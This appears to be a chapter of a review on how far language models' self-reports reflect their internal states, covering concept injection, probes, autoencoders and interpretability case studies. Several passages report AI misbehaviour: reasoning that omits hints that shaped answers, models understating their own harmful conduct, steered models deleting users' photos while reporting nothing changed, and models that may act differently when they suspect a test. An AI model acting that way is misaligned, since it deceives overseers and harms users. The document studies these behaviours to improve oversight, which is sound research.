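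An ordinary decoder's output depends on how it was trained. Kozuch and Kok say that the colour a neural state represents is determined by which colour of stimulus evokes it. They also point out that white sand can look orange at sunset while still seeming to be white sand. Suppose one team trains a decoder with labels for the colours of surfaces, seen in many kinds of light, and another team uses labels for the colour of the light that reaches the eye. Given the same scan of someone on a beach at sunset, the first team's decoder might output "white" and the second team's "orange". If the viewer says "orange", she disagrees only with the first decoder, and neither of them has to be wrong about her brain or her experience.

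The words in a person's report, like the labels in a decoder's output, come from things outside the person's head. *Measuring Perceptual Consciousness* describes a participant, John, who learned to say "red" by hearing other people use the word for strawberries, blood and lips. Nobody has compared his experience of red with theirs, and two people with different experiences of strawberries could use the word in the same way.

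Researchers can test whether a conflict is about labels by trying to translate one vocabulary into the other. If the decoder outputs "white" in every case where viewers speak of white sand that looks orange, a single change of label removes the disagreement. If the decoder and the viewers agree on most trials but disagree on others of the same kind, no consistent relabelling will help, and at least one of them is probably wrong about the state. Relabelling doesn't help with Anton's syndrome either, because a patient who says that the psychiatrist is wearing a tie uses the word "tie" as everyone else does.

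## Experiments on what language models report about their own states

A language model learns most of its ways of talking about itself from human writing, much as a person learns the word "red" from other people. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives an example of the trouble this causes. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini, Google's language model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Gemini wrote six lines and listed six steps. The last step included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini has no means of doing. The other steps are ones a human poet might plausibly describe, and Gemini's training text contains many such descriptions.

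Comșa and Shanahan propose that a model's statement about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the statement. The list of steps does not meet this definition because imitation explains it much better than such a connection does. Researchers can test for the connection in a network by intervening on the state.

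### Explanations compared with the computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

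The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, but the network added differently. A model learns to do sums and to explain them from different examples, so nothing in its training forces its explanation to match its method. The question is also slightly ambiguous, because a teacher who asks a pupil how she got 95 often wants a valid method rather than an account of what she was thinking.

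Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to that answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

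This design is close to the one Nisbett and Wilson used on shoppers and students, but it improves on theirs because a researcher can give the same model the same question both ways. Doing so provides evidence about a single answer and not just a group average. However, a model's answers vary from run to run, so a few of the switches would have happened anyway.

When a model does mention the hint, though, this isn't good evidence of introspection, because anyone who read the prompt could guess that the hint mattered.

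### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with a method he calls concept injection, which plants a state inside the network that the text does not reveal. To get a vector that represents dust, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the activations just before its reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one, adding the dust vector to its activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

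A trial counted as a success if the model's reply was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Another language model graded the replies. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, succeeded about 20% of the time. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the models Anthropic had released publicly claimed to detect one, so their actual false-positive rate is probably below about 3%.

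The 20% figure is for the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey found these by trying many settings on 50 concepts, so luck may have raised the figure, as it did in one of the EEG analyses. Weak injections usually went undetected, and very strong ones produced garbled text. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied the injection in words that the injection had plainly influenced. With the "ocean" vector, for example, it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

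These rates make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. If half the trials contain an injection, and the model denies every injection it fails to report, a correct positive report is almost conclusive. But a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%, because the model also denies 80% of injections.

The low false-call rate doesn't hold for all language models. Lindsey also tested models trained only to predict text, without further training as an assistant. They claimed to detect thoughts fairly often whether or not he had injected any, and none did better than chance overall.

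### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria. Two of them are accuracy and grounding. Accuracy requires the description to be true. Grounding requires it to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model's statement that it is a neural network is accurate, but it isn't grounded if the model only learned to say it in training. Injection experiments test grounding directly by changing the state and observing whether the report changes with it.

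Internality requires the influence to run inside the network and not through text that the model has already written. Comșa and Shanahan's example of successful introspection fails this test. They asked Gemini whether its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a low setting, it correctly concluded that the temperature was low, citing its consistent and unsurprising replies. (At a high setting, it gave a rambling reply that denied having such a parameter.) The temperature influenced the text and the text influenced the estimate, so the example meets their causal requirement. But anyone who read the text could have drawn the same conclusion. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, arguing that an introspective report must be more reliable than any method an outsider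 could use with the same amount of computation.

The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. If an experimenter injects "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about, the answer "I am thinking about love" might be an ordinary opening followed by the word that the injection made most likely. Lindsey requires the network to represent that it has the thought before saying so. He did not find such a representation directly, but he offers indirect evidence. He asked a yes-or-no question, and the vector for "dust" doesn't by itself favour "yes". He also checked that injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

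Only the detection and naming of the concept meet the criteria that Lindsey could test. The replies also contained phrases about how the thought felt, for instance that it was intense or came from outside. Lindsey says that these may be confabulated, since the question's wording suggests them and the experiment cannot confirm them.

He also tested whether a model uses its internal states when nobody asks about them. He inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model described the word as an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the word appeared, the model described the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations. But this second answer was false, because he had inserted the word himself, so a report that depends on internal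 states can still be wrong about what happened.

### Whether the models detect a thought or only something unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that researchers have been too quick to call such results introspection. They require privileged access, meaning that nobody could give the answer from the input alone, and second-order computation, meaning that the network represents its own representations. These requirements resemble internality and metacognitive representation, but Singh and colleagues apply them to the strong claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states. They accept that Lindsey defines introspection more modestly.

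Singh and colleagues began with an experiment by Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), who sorted sentences into two groups by the activations each sentence produced in the model. The model saw some sentences with their group labels and then labeled new ones fairly well, so it seemed to be reading its own activations. But a simple classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on the words before any layer of the network had processed them matched or beat the model. When they shuffled the training labels, so that the groups no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common group.

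In an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), models predicted how strongly a fact they had learned, such as the capital of France, and a contradicting statement in the prompt would each register in their layers. They chose among three levels for each prediction. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time for the learned fact and 54% for the contradiction. A classifier that received only the two names, in this example "France" and "Rome", was right 50% and 55% of the time.

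If a classifier does well from the words alone, we can't tell from the experiment whether the model also relied on the words. Similarly, the outsiders' guesses in the job-application experiment agreed with the readers' reports, so we can't tell from that agreement whether the readers relied on anything the outsiders lacked.

Concept injection doesn't have this weakness, since the injected concept never appears in the text. But Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, something unusual happened only when someone had altered the model's activations, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that something was unusual. They therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody altered its activations.

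Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on his two kinds of trial, with very few false positives. But they also often classified the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no alteration, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen mostly chose no alteration.

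The objection is strong against the claim that models know when someone has tampered with their activations, but weaker against the claim that they notice something about their internal state. An instruction to be obsessed with bread presumably changes the activations too, and a person can notice a strange thought without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues agree that mistaking the source of a change does not rule out genuine monitoring. They could not repeat the test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

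In openly available models, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that a model can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept. Hahami and colleagues (2025) traced the apparent detections of Llama-3.1-8B to a general shift towards answering "yes".

### How networks detect an injection

A better test would avoid yes-or-no questions, since a model can drift towards "yes". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled words and added a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to output the label of the affected word or "none". The researchers scored the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw conclusions from its own text, and they didn't need another model to grade it.

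| Model | Correct position, with an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Vectors in random directions did not work, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. However, the false-call rates were between 11% and 37%, far above those of Lindsey's production models. When the labels were digits in scrambled order, LLaMA picked a position on 87% of the trials without an injection. The accuracy figures are also inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in an earlier run.

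The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible for these reports. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers found 32 heads in the middle layers, 3–4% of the total, that influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and called them gate heads. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" influenced which position it reported. When the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model began to report positions. The reverse swap suppressed the reports.

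The most informative test combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run on 38–40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run on 3–5%. Detecting a change and locating it are therefore largely separate steps. An earlier study by Macar and colleagues (2026) also found two stages, in which some features carry evidence of an injection and suppress others that produce a default answer of "no". This arrangement appeared during the later training on human preferences, which fits Lindsey's finding of no detection ability in models without that training.

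These mechanisms address part of the reality check by showing that the report depends on the injected state through a specific route inside the network, and is more than the injected word leaking into the answer. It is still unclear whether the gate heads represent the state or just respond to it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Such a rule would be accurate and grounded, but few people would call it self-awareness.

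Zou and colleagues also found that some concepts are easier to locate than others, and that the size of the disturbance explains little of the difference. At the gate heads, the easier concepts produced changes only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as the harder ones did, but 1.2 to 1.8 times as well matched to what the heads respond to. A strong state can therefore have little effect on the report.

### Ratings that change what they rate

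Developers who want to know about a model's ordinary states often ask it to rate them. Anthropic, for example, has asked its models to rate their own sentiment in welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). After each turn, they asked the model separately how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was on a scale from 0 to 9. They didn't leave these questions in the conversation.

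The ratings hardly tracked the probe scores. Over a conversation, the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose. Within a turn, the happiness rating was weakly related to the probe score in all eight models. Even when a model's ratings of a state had a clear positive relationship with the probe scores, the probe explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings on average.

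Asking for a rating also changed the probe's reading. Martorell and Bianchi compared the reading at the start of the reply to the rating question with the reading at the start of the reply to the next ordinary message, and found a median difference of 3.1 standard deviations, which is very large. In the combinations with a clear positive relationship, the probe's reading after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings. The rating seems to describe a state that the question helped to produce. In people, too, reporting an emotion can change the emotional response.

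The shift may have little to do with emotion, because a question about the length of the previous reply, with no mention of feeling, moved the probe just as far. The researchers had trained the probes on whole replies, so the reading at a single position after a question that asks for a number may partly reflect the format of the exchange. The closer match after the question is also less impressive because the model computes the rating from the activations at that same position.

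Martorell and Bianchi therefore intervened by pushing the activations along the probe's direction, as if to make the model happier or less happy, and then asking for a rating. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings are grounded to that extent, but they are not specific. A rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 cases, and picking at random among the four probes would give 8 on average. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In LLaMA 8B, the happiness rating tracked the probe for interest far better than the probe for happiness. A rating of "7 out of 10 for happiness" may therefore reflect something real about the model's state without showing which part of it.

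### A pain state that models do not report

Martorell and Bianchi's conversations had no planted state, so the correct rating was unknown. Ferrara (2026) planted one in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of several models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. They also found that adding it to fine-tuned models made them much more likely to press a button described as deleting a user's photographs or the model's own weights.

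Ferrara added the pain direction to three models while they read an ordinary task and wrote an answer. He then asked in a new question whether anything had changed, and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. He also tested the two Qwen models with a small add-on from the earlier study that removes their trained tendency to deny feelings.

A model might report that something is wrong only because its answer reads oddly. To control for this, he had the models reread the same altered answer without the vector and asked the same question. He also ran trials with no vector and trials with random vectors that disrupted the output as much as the pain vector did.

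Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, and without the add-on it answered that nothing had changed all 17,640 times. The two smaller models did not name pain in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In the remaining combination, Llama-3.1-8B named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of 120 when it saw only the altered text.

A probe reading the activations just before the report could still tell pain from sadness at least 98% of the time, compared with 58–77% from the altered text alone. The vectors also affected what the models chose to do. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain vector and 16–29% under the sadness vector. The effect was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which chose deletion in 30–44% of trials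 under the pain vector and 7–20% under the sadness vector.

Ferrara had switched the vector off before the model answered, so the model may no longer have been in the state. He therefore repeated the experiment with the vector on throughout. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of its reports. As a control, he asked it about the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, and it named pain in 38% of those cases too. The vector was affecting everything the model wrote about emotions, so its self-reports carried no extra information.

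The pain vector may be mislabelled, which could partly explain why the models didn't report pain. When Llama completed sentences under the vector, it never used a word for physical pain, but wrote words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless". At the higher strength, outside judges classed most of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's reports as sadness. If the vector represents something closer to self-reproach than to pain, a model that doesn't choose "pain" from a list is not clearly wrong. The relabelling test would help here, but a wrong label can't explain the whole conflict, because the models usually answered that nothing had changed.

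When steered toward sadness or fear, the models named the emotion more often about themselves than about the neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 percentage points. Ferrara's results therefore don't rule out self-report in models of this size, and they are weak evidence about larger models such as Claude. They do show that a state can alter what a model does while the model reports, under many wordings, that all is normal. They don't show that any model feels pain, since the steering direction is a pattern that goes with descriptions of pain.

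### Predictions of a model's own behaviour

A model's report about its own behaviour is easier to check than a report about its internal state, because researchers can observe the behaviour. It is hard to show that a correct prediction comes from self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson's requirement that a report be more accurate than an informed outsider's guess applies directly to models, and the outsider can be another model.

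Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour and trained other models on the same information about it. Models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. The researchers acknowledge that a model could do this by simulating the answer it would give and then describing that answer, which takes privileged access but no representation of its own states. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found weaker evidence of privileged access in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They compared models' explicit judgements about language with what the models' internal probabilities implied. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities somewhat better than they matched other models' probabilities, but this advantage largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for how similar the models were.

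In the broadest comparison, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured twelve model set-ups from six companies on nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, lies under pressure or misuses a tool. Each test has many conditions, such as the different school and university subjects in the test of abandoning correct answers. They asked each model to predict its own rate for every condition and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

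| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own answer, with its record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's own answer, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
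| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about AI agents in general instead of "you" did no harm. The other models' answers have an advantage partly because they are averaged, which reduces random error. A fairer comparison is between how well one model's answers fit its own behaviour and how well they fit other models' behaviour. They fit its own behaviour better by only 0.02. The large models from the leading companies predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller models did.

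This could mean that the models have no self-knowledge, or that they behaved too similarly for self-knowledge to help. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model. The share was only about 4% for a test of ability, because models find the same subjects hard, so a prediction about AI in general is about as good as any. The share was as high as 97% in tests where a model acts on a user's behalf under a company's policy, and self-predictions were weak there too. But the models saw only the opening of a long interaction in those tests, so they may have failed at forecasting rather than at self-knowledge.

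The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that it understated its harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points compared with its answer to the same question about AI agents in general. A model's description of its own conduct is therefore mostly a theory of how AI systems behave, adjusted to make the model look better.

### Training models to report

Developers could train models to give better reports, as Ferrara did with the pain state. He trained a small add-on on 80 tasks in which the written answers were the same whether or not he had added a vector, so only the activations could reveal the condition. With the add-on, the models reported the right condition on all 40 new tasks, so their earlier failure to report it was not due to an inability to put the information into words. But when he added directions that were not used in training, the models named these correctly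 in at most 6% of cases and often reported that nothing had changed. Training had taught them to name certain patterns rather than to examine their states in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injected concepts and similarly found that the skill extended only to concepts whose vectors were close to those in the training set.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their ordinary operation. Some networks contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. Geiping asked the models which expert a certain layer had ranked highest for a word such as "cat". A layer can have as many as 256 experts, so a guess is unlikely to be right, and the text of the conversation doesn't contain the answer. Because training changes the network, he read the correct answer from it at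 each step. Stored answers would have taught the model to describe an earlier version of itself, as happened to some degree when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour.

The models learned to answer most of these questions, but not the one about what share of the work the top expert had received. When two experts were almost tied, the models named one of the two but could not tell which one the network had used. Geiping compares the ability to answer such questions to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because the answer exists whether or not anyone asks. He found little change in the models' honesty or in how faithfully they explained themselves, so his results don't support the hope that practice on checkable questions will carry over to uncheckable ones.

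### Whether report and behaviour share a cause

Models can also give accurate reports without being trained to report. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) train a model to choose on behalf of fictional characters, each of whom gives randomly assigned weights to the attributes of a product or other option. Gregor Samsa, for example, might weigh a washing machine's noise much more heavily than its price. During training, the model sees only pairs of options and which one the character would pick. Because the weights are random, the model can't infer them from common sense. The researchers then ask the model, in a separate conversation, how much each attribute counts for the character.

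In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tracked how the choices and reports of a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 changed during training. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the characters' preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its own choices. By 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had not trained it to report. Smaller models learned to choose well but not to report. A 14-billion-parameter model reported much better if the researchers let only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers change, which forced it to store the preferences in its early layers.

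Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model's preferences must be represented early enough in the network for the parts that produce descriptions to use them. If so, a grounded report and the behaviour it describes should rely on the same components. To test this, they made 32 pairs of models, each with one that reported its preferences accurately and one that did not, and scored how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. They also ranked the components by their importance for one task, kept only the top ones and tested the models on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect.

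This is the closest any of these experiments comes to checking a report without knowing whether its content is true. It works better for groups than for single models because the scores varied a good deal within each group. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82% of the time. The comparison is also confounded, because all the accurate reporters started from the 3,000-step model and all the inaccurate ones from the 1,000-step model. The similarity could therefore reflect some other difference between the two starting points.

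Atkinson and colleagues point out that a low score is not strong evidence against a report, because a model could reach the right answer in another way, as a person may correctly guess why she chose something. Morris and Plunkett use the term "causal bypassing" for such reports, which are accurate but don't depend on the states they describe.

### Which states a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) addresses why models can report some states and not others. Verbalizable representations are those that a model can put into words. The title refers to global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which many specialised processes run at once without the person knowing about them. According to the theory, information becomes available for speech, memory and decisions only when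 it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the rest of the brain.

If a network has a similar workspace, a state could affect the network without being reportable, because the parts that produce sentences would read only from the workspace. This would explain why Ferrara's probe, which can read any pattern in the activations, found the pain state when the model's answers didn't mention it. It also fits the findings that a preference becomes reportable once the network stores it early enough, and that the gate heads respond to how closely a change matches what they read rather than to its size.

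Ferrara's attempts to force a report show where the workspace account needs more detail. He added the pain direction at the position where the model begins its answer, after each of seven layers in turn. At best, Llama named pain in 5 of 60 trials and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 1 of 60. Placing a pattern where the answer begins is evidently not enough to make it reportable. Yet his trained add-on made the same state reportable without error, so the limit is what the network has learned to read, which training can change. Testing the account would require predicting, before questioning the model, which planted states it will name.

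## Tools that read a network's internal states

Ferrara's probe could tell pain from sadness while the models answered that nothing had changed. Its results were easy to believe because he had planted the state himself. Most people who use such a tool don't know what state the network is in, so they need some other reason to trust the output.

### How far to trust a probe

The weakest reason to believe that a probe detects what it was trained to detect is that it beats chance on held-out examples. This shows that the activations differ between the labelled groups, but the difference may not be the one the labels describe. Šekrst and Geld recount how an image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. A probe trained to detect lies could do well for a similar reason if the lies in its training data were shorter than the true statements.

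A flexible probe can also learn a task without much help from the network. A probe trained to tell nouns from verbs, for example, may memorise which words are nouns and use the activation only to identify the word. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it could do only by memorising the labels. If a probe scores 97% on nouns and verbs and 60% on the random labels, the activations probably contain grammatical information, but if it scores 95% on the random labels, the 97% is little evidence of that.

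Neither check shows that the network uses the information. Ritchie and colleagues reject the decoder's dictum for brain scans, and it is no more reliable for networks. However, researchers can test whether a network uses the information by removing it and seeing what changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that a probe's accuracy need not indicate how much the network's performance depends on the probed property.

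### What a probe reads and what drives the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between decodability and causality in a single probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements about topics such as cities and inventors, and instructed it to answer deceptively whether each was true. A probe rebuilt from earlier work separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

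To see what the probe relied on, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a small number of features. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of activations, scaled by how strongly it is present. This autoencoder had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's and, separately, by how much a slight change in its strength would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features on each list had only 22 in common, though that is about nine times as many as expected by chance.

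They then removed 16 features at a time from the activations and let the model finish its answer. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contributed most to the probe's score in practice | 17.6% | 40% |
| Those high on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Those that best matched the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16% |
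| Those to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction changed the probe's reading about three times as much as removing those on both lists, but it changed half as many answers. Someone who inspected the probe's weights to find out what the model relied on would have picked mostly the wrong features. The probe was a much better guide when the researchers also accounted for how strongly each feature was active, as in the top row, because a feature can match the probe's direction but rarely be active.

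Removing the probe's direction entirely changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model does use that direction to some extent. But the probe could read the truth of nearly every statement, and most answers stayed the same without the direction, so what the probe read was not decisive for most statements.

The gap between the feature sets is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, removing features on both lists changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing features that only the probe favoured changed 8.5%. Of the changed answers, 86 went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way, which the researchers describe as a consistent direction. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of those 800 statements, so it had few "False" answers to change. About 12% of the "True" answers changed,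 compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The main results also come from one model, one layer and one task.

### The Dallas experiment

Researchers who remove an internal state can predict only that the answer may change. Replacing it with another state lets them predict the new answer, which is much harder to get right by accident. Šekrst and Geld describe the standard example, which comes from the study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues that also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which on the way to an answer, and found that a feature associated with Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

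The model named California's capital, as expected if a later step in the network takes whichever state it receives and supplies that state's capital. It would still have answered "Austin" if the Texas feature had been a by-product, and it might as well have answered "California" or "Los Angeles" if the California feature had only made California-related words more likely.

The researchers found these features in a replacement model, called a cross-layer transcoder, rather than in Claude itself. They had trained the replacement to imitate Claude using components that people can inspect. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so the graph primarily describes the replacement. The intervention partly addresses this problem, because the researchers read the new answer from Claude. If the replacement had misrepresented how Claude reached "Austin", swapping its features would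 probably not have produced "Sacramento".

It is not known whether the Texas feature corresponds to a single state inside Claude. The replacement model may combine several things that Claude keeps separate into one feature, or Claude may have other routes from Dallas to Austin that the graph omits. The swap could succeed in either case.

The method also takes a good deal of human effort, because people must analyse a separate graph for each prompt. A model in commercial use has millions of features and answers an enormous number of prompts, so researchers have looked for less laborious ways to get explanations of this kind.

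### How features get their names

A sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately from a few features, so nothing in the training makes those features readable. A person or a language model has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Researchers at OpenAI automated this in 2023 for individual neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and others later applied the method to features. Researchers test a name by using it to predict how active the neuron or feature will be on further text.

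A wrong name can pass this test. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for those three cities or for large cities in the southern United States. If the test texts mention no other places in Texas or the South, all three names predict the activity equally well. Their predictions differ only on new texts, such as a passage about Atlanta or a Texan ranch. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their test cannot distinguish a name that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it.

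As with the decoder on Twin Earth, the label comes from the examples people used to assign it, so examining the activation more closely won't correct it. An intervention can rule out some names, though. If the state stands for Texas, replacing it with the one for California should change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". We would have no reason to expect that change if the state stood for "large southern cities".

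### Natural language autoencoders

Most feature names are short phrases, and people have to write them after the training is over. Researchers at Anthropic tried to get whole descriptions directly from the training. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they describe a system that compresses an activation into a piece of English and then rebuilds the activation from the English. It works as follows:

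1. The researchers run a text through the model they want to study, the target model, and record an activation, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the target model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes four or five short snippets.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the description without seeing the activation and outputs a vector of the same size. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the researchers recorded.
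4. Training adjusts the reconstructor so that its vector comes closer to the original, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a close match.

No step requires the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on guesses by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, about what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of various snippets of text. The verbaliser learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. During the later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to this style.

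They score the result by the share of variance recovered:

variance recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means they are perfect. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.15, the score is 0.70. The head start alone brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, so the reconstructions still missed a fifth to two fifths of the variation.

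### Case studies on Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and checked their findings by other methods. In one case, they gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the tool's description already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time.

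Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the language of the answer well before the model began to use it. In the Russian example, they did so before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

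In a third case, the model had to do a sum using a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this account.

These cases show that the descriptions can lead researchers to something true. The language example is the most persuasive, because the faulty data existed independently of the tool and anyone with access could inspect it. But the researchers chose which cases to present, and a tool that produces many suggestions will sometimes produce a good one.

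### Whether a model suspects a test

Developers run safety tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect the suspicion when the model doesn't mention it. They had the verbaliser describe the activations at 50 random positions in each of the model's responses, then asked another language model whether each description showed awareness of being tested. They counted a conversation as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did.

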